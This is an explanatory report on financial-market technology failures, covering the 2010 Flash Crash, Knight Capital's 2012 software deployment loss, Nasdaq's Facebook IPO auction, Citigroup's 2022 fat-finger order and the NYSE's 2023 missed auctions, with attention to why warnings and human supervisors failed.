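People have also disagreed about how forcefully the program sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another study titled *The Flash Crash*, examined the program's own trading and found that half of its sell orders were market orders. If so, the program was using up the remaining bids as well as waiting for buyers.

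### What did high-frequency traders do?

More than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers in one survey blamed the turbulence mainly on computer systems and high-frequency trading, according to a slide presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues.

To test this idea, Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the buying and selling account in every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 active accounts. The economists looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time. An account's position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5 percent of its trading volume, and its position during the day had to stay within a much narrower range. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They based the labels on the three days before the crash, so an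 account's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its group.

The economists then compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with current and recent price changes, to see whether the usual relationship between the two changed when prices fell. It changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

High-frequency traders and market makers could not take on much of the mutual fund company's order. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to traders who were willing to hold larger positions, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time.

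High-frequency traders could have done harm on 6 May without changing how they traded. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34 percent of the buying that used up offers at the best price, but about 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the price rose. They sold in the same way before price falls, and the pattern was similar on 6 May. Routinely taking the last good bids just before a fall may do little damage in a deep market, but it can speed up the decline when hardly any bids are left.

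Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious about this point over time. In 2011, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. In a 2014 version, they wrote that the firms had "contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants." The summary of the published article contains neither claim, only the finding that the firms' trading pattern did not change.

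The study's records cover completed trades but not orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them. A firm that withdrew thousands of bids at 2:45 would have helped to empty the order book, but its cancellations would not appear in the data. The study is also not an independent check on the official account, since several of its authors worked for the CFTC and the staff report drew on an early version of their analysis.

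### Did the links between markets fail?

In the official account, arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue instead that the crash became worse because arbitrage broke down.

When arbitrage works, a person who sells E-Minis can indirectly reach buyers in other markets. If arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller can sell only to people trading E-Minis at that moment, and a large seller in a hurry must accept much lower prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this can be extremely expensive, which suggests that the mutual fund company was one of the losers that afternoon.

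Their evidence comes from comparing prices across markets over very short intervals. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they wrote that prices for the same share diverged across trading venues just before the crash. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

Both accounts can be right if they describe different minutes. Arbitrageurs could have carried the selling into the share market at first and then stopped trading when they no longer trusted the prices. The E-Mini would then have lost an important source of buyers.

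The order of events does not prove the case, however. If buyers were abandoning a particular share, its prices might diverge just before they collapsed, and the divergence would be only an early symptom. Delayed data can also create price gaps that no one could have traded on, as it did in 1987. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

### Was there a warning in the order flow?

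Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, looked for signs of trouble in the hours before the fall. They started from a problem every market maker faces. If most customers are selling because they know or have guessed something the market maker doesn't, it keeps buying just before prices drop. They call such trading toxic, and a market maker that meets too much of it will eventually stop quoting.

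They tried to detect it with a measure called VPIN, short for "volume-synchronised probability of informed trading". It divides trading into groups of equal size, such as 1,000 contracts each, however long each group takes to fill. It then uses price movements to estimate how many contracts in each group came from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers:

VPIN = average of (difference between buying and selling ÷ size of group)

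A group with 500 contracts of selling and 500 of buying scores 0. A group with 800 contracts of selling and 200 of buying scores 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. The published measure averages this score over many recent groups. The three researchers found that it was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, which would fit the shrinking order book.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) challenged the result in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that the measure peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it appeared to predict turbulence mostly because it was closely related to trading volume, which anyone can observe directly. Even a reliable warning would have shown only that the market was fragile, not what triggered the crash.

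### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade.

A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the fake orders. Sarao's program kept moving his sell orders as the price changed, so that they stayed visible but far enough above the price to avoid being filled.

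According to the charges, the program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the book for more than two hours on 6 May. At times these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all E-Mini sell orders. Sarao cancelled them at about 2:40 p.m. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and was sentenced to a year of home detention in 2020.

His guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. The CFTC publicly claimed only that he had contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions behind the crash. This is plausible, since some buyers may have lowered or withdrawn their bids in response to his fake orders.

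There are good reasons to doubt that Sarao did much more. He removed his orders about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began, which should have eased the pressure on prices if it had any immediate effect. He had also used similar tactics on many other days without causing a crash. The mutual fund company sold about $1.9 billion of contracts during the decline, roughly ten times the value of Sarao's displayed but unfilled orders. Economists who examined the entire order book, including orders that never traded, thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash, though they attached heavy caveats to any claim about its causes, including their own.

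### Trigger, amplifiers and underlying weakness

The mutual fund company's order remains the most likely trigger. It was unusually large, it began nine minutes before the steepest fall, and the amount it sold matched the shortage of long-term buyers. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", but he described this sale as the point when nervous markets "went into shock".

The order's size alone could not have caused the crash. In the 12 months before 6 May, two traders, one of them the same company, had each sold at least as many E-Minis in a single day without causing a flash crash. On 6 May, the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute in the 13 minutes before the pause, and prices fell. In the six or so minutes after the pause, buyers had returned, and prices rose even though the program was selling more than 6,000 contracts a minute.

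The underlying weakness was therefore the market's small and unreliable supply of buyers. High-frequency traders and market makers together always held fewer than 6,000 E-Minis, less than a twelfth of the company's order, and had no duty to hold more or even to keep trading. On most days this did not matter, because a longer-term buyer soon appeared. The same "illusion of liquidity" had misled portfolio insurers in 1987.

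Several things amplified the fall once it began. High-frequency traders resold their contracts, arbitrageurs spread the selling to shares, and trading firms' programs shut down together. Investors' stop-loss orders then reached exchanges that had lost most of their bids. Researchers have been unable to determine how much each added to the fall. CME's 5 percent figure suggests that the volume rule did less damage in the final minutes than the official account implies, and that the loss of bids did more.

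Stub quotes made the damage worse at the end. Without them, an investor who tried to sell Accenture shares at the worst moment would have found no bid and kept the shares, instead of selling them for a penny. Stub quotes did not contribute to the E-Mini's fall or drive away Accenture's buyers.

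## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million through one software deployment?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order-routing software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that no customer had asked for. Its technicians had installed an update on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held faulty code from years earlier. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares.

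The main source for what went wrong is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, issued on 16 October 2013. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. But the firm had good reason to contest any serious mistake before agreeing to the order.

Knight was one of the largest market makers in US shares, with about 10 percent of all trading. Six weeks before the failure, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a House subcommittee that the firm spent tens of millions of dollars a year on technology and called its data centres "some of the largest and most reliable in the industry" (*Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*, 2012).

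### Old code and a reused flag

The router, known as SMARS, received orders from other parts of Knight's system. It split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where it could still run. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the program once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop. Nobody retested the function, and the defect did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

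The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. To switch this code on, Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A flag, or feature toggle, is a stored value that controls whether a block of code runs, as *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) explains. An order with the flag set to "yes" would trigger the new code on an updated server, but Power Peg on a server without the update.

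The reuse was therefore safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server before the first flagged order arrived. Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and one technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

Some later accounts attribute the faulty deployment to an automatic installation script. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a script that "failed silently", and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that it failed when network connections dropped. In its findings, the SEC mentioned no script, only a technician who did not copy the code. The technician may have used one, but the official findings are the better evidence. Either way, comparing the software on all eight servers would have exposed the problem.

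### Why the router kept sending orders

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. The table shows what happens with and without a working counter.

| Child orders completed | Shares bought | With a counter: shares still to buy | Without a counter: shares the router still tries to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
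| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 0, so it stops | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | – | 300 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | 300 |

Without the counter, purchases don't change the router's instructions. Even after a thousand child orders, the router still operates as if the customer needs 300 shares, so it keeps sending more orders until something outside the program stops it.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. The customers needed only the shares they had ordered, so Knight was left with the rest.

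When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the seven updated servers handled the new programme's orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about the next 45 minutes, the faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. By Joyce's figures, Knight normally made about 4 million trades in a day.

The 4 million figure counts completed trades, but the SEC (2013) called them orders in its press release, and many later accounts repeat this. There were also millions of orders, but the SEC never gave an exact count.

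### How the unwanted shares became a loss

Knight ended up owning unwanted shares in 80 stocks, a long position of about $3.5 billion. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 other stocks, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

The two positions were almost the same size, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had little effect on Knight. But its own trading had moved prices against it in both groups of stocks. Suppose a share normally trades at $10.00. If a faulty router buys so many that the price rises to $10.40, the firm overpays and loses money when the price returns to $10.00. The firm also loses money if the router sells until the price falls to $9.60 and the firm then buys the shares back at $10.00.

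Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume in 75 of the stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent, and Knight did over half of the trading. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that shares in the tiny company Wizzard Software rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

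*Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) appears to study the same incident, which it describes as a glitch at a high-frequency market-making firm. It found that the firm's trading moved the prices of the stocks in which it built large positions by about 4 percent, and that prices took a day to return to normal. Large investors outside the firm also paid more to trade for over a week.

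A 4 percent reversal on positions of $6.65 billion would cost at most about $270 million, well short of Knight's $460 million loss. Much of the rest probably came from unwinding the positions quickly, which pushes prices against the trader again. *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch*, a Reuters story in Business Standard based on Wall Street Journal reporting, put the total position at about $7 billion at one point and $4.6 billion by the end of the day.

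Nearly all of Knight's mistaken trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only beyond set prices, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*. In Wizzard, for example, it cancelled trades at $4.68 or more. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, quotes Schapiro, still chair of the SEC, as saying that rules adopted after the 2010 crash had given the market certainty by making clear which trades exchanges could cancel.

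Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, in a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million including related costs such as professional fees.

### Unread e-mails and a tool that could not stop orders

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., SMARS processed some orders for early trading that also qualified for the new programme. These orders caused an internal system to send e-mails that referred to SMARS and identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before 9:30.

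Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that the e-mails gave Knight a "potential opportunity" to correct the problem. The word "potential" is fair, because the e-mails were easy to misread. Someone who did not know that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers at all could have taken "disabled" as good news.

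SMARS had few checks of its own once trading began. It limited an order's price to within 9.5 percent of the best market price when the order arrived. This limit did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, and the 212 orders were among them. Even if the limit had applied, it would have helped little, because a router can lose a great deal of money by repeating an order at a reasonable price.

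The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight used it partly to hold trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order, and the faulty code was producing millions of these trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Over the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they would have passed the limit in under a minute and a half.

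Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. They were using PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after trades took place. PMON could not stop orders and did not send automatic alerts. It also did not show the limits, so users had to know them already. Under the heavy volume that morning, it fell behind and gave inaccurate reports. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

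### The attempted repair

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

Going back to the old code was a natural thing to try, since engineers often do this when a new program fails on its first day. But the old version had worked only because nobody was sending it orders with the flag set. Flagged orders were still arriving on 1 August, so removing the new code from the other seven servers made them run Power Peg too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

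The SEC did not say when the team removed the code, so it is unclear how much of the loss followed from this decision. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so delay was expensive. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have interrupted some customers' trading, but it would have let the team look for the cause without adding to the unwanted positions. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect it.

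Joyce later blamed a "large software bug" that triggered "dormant" code, according to *Schapiro*, an article in the trade magazine Financial Planning. That reasonably describes how the trading started, but it does not explain why the firm let it continue for 45 minutes.

### An earlier loss of $7.5 million

In October 2011, ten months before the router failed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because another of its systems traded on test data. The firm had used the data over a weekend to practise recovering from a disaster, and one of its market-making desks mistakenly kept generating quotes from it on Monday morning.

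The firm responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery list. These measures addressed that desk's problem, but Knight did not ask whether other systems could also send large numbers of mistaken orders. The SEC found that Knight had limited itself to changes that would "prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

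Knight's wider reviews had a similar weakness. Since July 2011, a new SEC rule had required brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight's staff responded mainly by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required. Because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation, though correcting the wording would not have stopped any of the orders.

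Elsewhere in the firm, Knight already had some of the safeguards that its router lacked. Other groups had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

### What could have prevented or limited the loss

The table lists the main gaps the SEC identified, in the order the missing controls could have helped. The SEC said that retesting, a second check of the installation and proper use of the e-mails could each have caught the problem in time. The other assessments are inferred from how the fault worked.

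| Missing control | When it could have helped | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unused code or safeguarding it against activation | From 2003 | Power Peg could not have run by accident |
| Retesting Power Peg after moving its counter | 2005 | Knight could have found that the function no longer knew when to stop |
| A second technician's check of the installation | From 27 July 2012, before the market opened on 1 August | Knight could have found the missed server and prevented the loss |
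| Including the error e-mails in system monitoring | From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August | Staff would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault |
| Comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it | Soon after 9:30 a.m. | An automatic stop could have kept the loss small |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders | Once positions reached the limit | The loss would have depended on the size of the limit |
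| Automatic alerts from the monitoring tool | Once an account exceeded its limit | Staff might have recognised the danger sooner |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | As soon as staff saw the unexplained positions | Knight could have stopped trading before attempting repairs |

The controls in the first four rows could have prevented this accident. The second technician's check would probably have taken the least work, since it meant examining eight servers. But it would have caught only an incomplete installation. If the new code had contained a similar fault and Knight had copied it correctly to all eight servers, they would have passed the check.

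Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have covered both cases. In the 300-share example, an automatic check could have stopped the router when it tried to buy the 301st share, whatever the cause. Such a check would have needed to run separately from the code it was checking, because Power Peg's own counter had been disconnected for seven years without anyone noticing.

### The rescue, the merger and the penalty

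In September 2011, Knight's shareholders' equity (what it owned minus what it owed) was $1.4 billion, about three times the loss. The firm nearly failed anyway because it relied on short-term funding and on other firms' willingness to trade with it. In a notice after the loss, Knight Capital Group (2012) said that customers and trading partners had lost confidence and that the money it needed for routine operations might become unavailable from one day to the next.

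Before the market opened on Monday 6 August, five days after the failure, Knight completed a deal to raise $400 million from a group of financial firms that included Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The firms received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, or roughly 73 percent of the company. A share issue of this size normally required a shareholder vote, but the stock exchange's rules allowed an exception when the delay would endanger a company's survival.

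Knight and the SEC gave different accounts of how far the firm's finances had deteriorated. Knight reported that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their net capital requirements, the minimum liquid resources a broker must hold, "at all times". The SEC later referred to "significant net capital problems" but did not say that Knight had fallen below the minimum.

The loss did not bankrupt Knight, although some accounts, including *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, state that it did. In December 2012, Knight agreed to merge with GETCO, a trading firm that had taken part in its rescue. They completed the merger on 1 July 2013 and formed a new company, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013). Knight's shareholders could choose $3.75 in cash for each share, according to Finextra's *Getco takeover of Knight Capital wins regulatory approval* (2013).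 That was two and a half times the $1.50 that investors had paid per share in the rescue less than 11 months earlier. Most of the gain from Knight's recovery therefore went to its rescuers rather than to those who had owned it before the failure. Virtu, another trading firm, bought the merged company in July 2017, according to Markets Media's *Virtu Closes KCG Deal* (2017).

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its trading loss, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers, enforced its capital limits and responded to incidents. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the SEC had published no formal guidance on the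 rule, so other brokers would have to learn from this order what the SEC expected.

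## Why did warnings and human supervisors not stop the errors?

Knight Capital's faulty router traded for 45 minutes, although staff had received 97 e-mails about the error and could see unwanted positions building up. People with the authority to step in were also present at three other well-documented failures. In May 2012, Nasdaq's managers removed a safety check so that trading in Facebook shares could begin. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings and sent $189 billion of mistaken sell orders for execution. In January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange left a backup system running overnight, and most of the next morning's opening auctions did not take place.

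Carelessness played a part in all three cases, but it does not explain why so many other people missed the mistakes. Most of them misunderstood or only partly understood what their systems were doing.

### Why Facebook's opening auction kept restarting

When a company first sells its shares to the public, the exchange opens trading in them with an auction. At Nasdaq, one program collected the buy and sell orders and calculated the price at which the most shares would trade. Another program, the matching engine, then matched the orders at that price.

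Traders could cancel orders even during the one or two milliseconds that the calculation took. A validation check therefore compared the orders in the calculation with those in the matching engine. If someone had cancelled an order in the meantime, the check failed and the calculation started again.

The SEC described the flaw in this design in its settled order, *In the Matter of The NASDAQ Stock Market, LLC* (2013), which Courthouse News quoted at length. Each new calculation included only the first waiting cancellation and any new orders that had arrived before that cancellation. So three waiting cancellations required three more calculations, and more cancellations could arrive while those were running. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

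| Calculation | Quiet opening: new cancellations | Quiet opening: cancellations still waiting | Busy opening: new cancellations | Busy opening: cancellations still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, so the auction goes ahead | 2 | 6 |

In the quiet opening, the program catches up within a few milliseconds. In the busy one, it falls further behind with every attempt.

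Nasdaq had used the check in public offerings since December 2010. Before the Facebook sale, it tested its systems with up to 40,000 orders, but on 18 May 2012 it received more than 496,000. Two days later, its chief executive, Robert Greifeld, said the systems had fallen into a "loop", and the company blamed "poor design", according to Treasury & Risk's *Software blamed for Nasdaq glitch* (2012).

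### The check that Nasdaq removed

The auction was due at 11:05 a.m. As the delay grew, senior managers held an emergency conference call. The engineers could see that the validation check was holding up the auction, but they did not know why it kept failing. They suggested switching to a duplicate matching engine and deleting the code that ran the check.

According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the SEC's findings, the managers understood that under this plan some orders that traders had cancelled would trade anyway. They decided that Nasdaq would take the other side of those trades itself, although it had no rule allowing this. They did not discuss the alternative of telling the traders that their cancellations had failed.

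The managers did not expect two other consequences. The program that calculated the price had fallen 19 minutes behind while it was looping. When the auction finally ran at 11:30, it used the orders as they had stood at 11:11 and left out more than 38,000 later ones that should have traded. A real-time status check would have revealed the lag, but nobody ran one. The managers also did not know that the trade confirmation program depended on a successful validation check. With that check gone, Nasdaq's members stopped receiving confirmations and could not tell how many Facebook shares they owned.

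About 8,000 of the omitted orders entered the market when ordinary trading began. The other 30,000 stayed stuck for more than two hours. Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, wrote that Wall Street "was flying blind". Nasdaq itself had sold more than 3 million Facebook shares it did not own, worth about $129 million, and did not learn the size of this position until the afternoon.

Nasdaq said in a later Federal Register filing (2013) that it had gone ahead because, on the information available, it expected no effects beyond the delay. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to absorb cancelled orders, which shows that the managers expected at least some errors. Still, hundreds of thousands of orders were waiting, and the engineers had offered a quick repair.

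The managers' refusal to halt trading afterwards is harder to defend. When they discussed a halt, they already knew that confirmations were missing, two price feeds were faulty, and the auction's volume differed from the last projection by 6.3 million shares. They kept the market open because they expected to fix the problems within minutes. A large market maker then pleaded for a halt so that firms could work out what they owned, but the managers did not reconsider.

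### Who lost money on Facebook's first day

The auction set Facebook's opening price at $42.00, and the shares later traded lower. Nasdaq's rules normally limited its payments for this kind of failure to $500,000 a month, or to its insurance payout if that was larger. For Facebook's opening, it offered up to $62 million. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reviewed the claims and found $44.0 million valid.

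| Who lost | What went wrong | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers whose auction orders never traded | They missed the $42.00 price | $20.4 million |
| Sellers whose auction orders traded late | They received less than $42.00 | $10.0 million |
| Brokers with buy orders at exactly $42.00 | Without confirmations, they bought again or let customers cancel, and ended up with unwanted shares | $3.0 million |
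| Brokers whose customers had bid more than $42.00 | They let customers cancel, then learned that the orders had traded | $10.7 million |

Nasdaq reduced the last group's claims by 30 percent, because those brokers should have expected the orders to trade.

The damage exceeded the total. IR Impact's *NASDAQ to pay $62 mn in compensation over Facebook IPO* (2013) reported that investors claimed losses in the hundreds of millions. Anyone who accepted a payment had to give up every other claim over the opening auction. The bank UBS called this a "fundamentally unfair dilemma", according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626* (2013). Knight Capital supported the compensation plan but objected to the same condition in a letter dated four weeks after its own failure. One eligible firm, apparently UBS, went to arbitration instead of taking part.

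Nasdaq also paid a $10 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) described as the largest ever against an exchange. Nasdaq had made about $10.8 million when it bought shares to close its accidental short position.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

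An unrelated data failure then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

The next table shows how the basket moved through Citigroup's systems. The figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms.

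| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Automatic blocks on the order screen stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |
| Orders still active when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |

An execution algorithm was spreading the orders over the rest of the day, so Citigroup sold only a small part of the basket in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Even so, within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain stood just over 4 percent below its previous close. The FCA wrote only that the two events "coincided", but the timing and size of the selling make it very likely that the order caused much of the fall.

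Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the subsidiary £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30 percent discount for settling.

### 711 warnings in one window

Citigroup's order screen had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were in effect warnings that a trader could dismiss. The software listed both kinds together in one pop-up window. The mistaken basket produced 711 lines, of which 65 were hard blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling.

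In the warning window, the trader could either cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once. The trader overrode them without reading the full list. One warning should have shown the basket's total value, but because of the missing market data it showed only a message that the value could not be found.

A final confirmation window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The length of the earlier list cannot explain this click, because the window displayed the total clearly.

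Habit is a more likely explanation. In November 2020, another order from the same desk had gone wrong after a trader closed a similar pop-up. That trader said the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Suppose a trader sees 20 such windows a day, or 5,000 over 250 working days, and only one of them points to a serious mistake. The trader can dismiss the other 4,999 without harm, and each dismissal makes the next one easier. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate.

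Citigroup also had staff who monitored orders after they left the trader's screen. The team that normally did this was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. The trading system then took about six seconds to produce 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the covering desk did not pass the alerts on. As share prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why.

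A separate risk team received only 8 of 234 alerts about suspended orders because its software filtered out the rest. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Adding more alerts would not have fixed the problem, because the other team already had too many to use.

### The New York Stock Exchange's missing auctions

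On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) turned on a backup trading system during maintenance and did not shut it down afterwards. GRC Report's *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Million After Systems Failure Disrupts Thousands of Trades* says they sent the shutdown command to the primary system by mistake.

The backup system was already running when the primary system began its normal start-up after midnight. The backup connected to the industry's shared price feed first and sent "zero quotes" (placeholders without real prices), according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*. The SEC found that this overlap caused the primary system to treat the opening auctions for 2,824 securities as already complete.

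An opening auction combines the orders that have built up overnight and finds one price for them. Without it, the first orders at 9:30 a.m. traded against whatever offers were in the order book. Prices jumped enough to set off automatic trading pauses in 84 securities. Traders were unsure whether their orders had gone through at the right prices, according to Reuters' *NYSE glitch leads to busted trades, prompts investigation* (2023).

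The exchange had no written procedures for checking that its auctions had taken place. Its staff did not realise that the auctions had been missed until about 10:09, almost 40 minutes after trading began. Counting the completed auctions at 9:31 would have exposed the failure, whatever its cause.

The exchange dealt with the damage mainly by cancelling trades. It published a list of 251 affected securities, and BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Mayhem Traced to a Staffer Who Left a Backup System Running* put the number of cancelled trades in the thousands. The exchange also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant to exclude them from the day's published high and low prices, according to its statement carried by Markets Media (2023). Marking the trades corrected the price record but did not compensate anyone.

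Traders whose losses remained after the cancellations were in a weaker position because the NYSE's rules, like Nasdaq's, limited the exchange's liability to members. In 2026, the NYSE agreed to pay $9 million to settle the SEC's charges.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a general version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and leave human supervisors to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. The supervisors' work therefore includes the hardest cases, which the designers could not plan for.

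Automation also removes the routine work that would have taught people to handle those cases. An operator who has spent years watching a reliable system may have little recent practice at running it by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

She also argued that people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and the research she cited put the limit at about half an hour. They also need time to understand what a system is doing before they can control it well, so operators at some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for the process. Citigroup's covering desk had eight minutes before the mistaken basket arrived, and it had its own clients to look after.

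Her argument fits Nasdaq well. Its opening and closing auctions had used a similar validation check since 2006, apparently without a failure on this scale, so the engineers would have had little practice at diagnosing one. They had to diagnose this one, their first, during one of the largest public offerings in history. The calculation also ran in a millisecond or two, far too fast for anyone to follow.

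The argument explains less about the Citigroup trader's mistake. Entering a basket and confirming its value were everyday tasks, and being used to closing pop-ups probably made the mistake more likely. Shutting down a backup system is also routine work. More training in emergencies might have helped Nasdaq's engineers, but a clearer order screen or an automatic limit would have helped the trader more.

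### Blocking controls and dismissible warnings

Citigroup's order allows an unusually direct comparison of hard and soft blocks, because both applied to the same basket at the same moment. Only the hard blocks stopped any of it, a total of $248 billion.

The hard blocks did not stop the other $196 billion because Citigroup had set them too loosely. Each order for a single company's shares could be worth up to $2 billion, and London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket limit since 2013, and by the time of the mistake it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the mistake.

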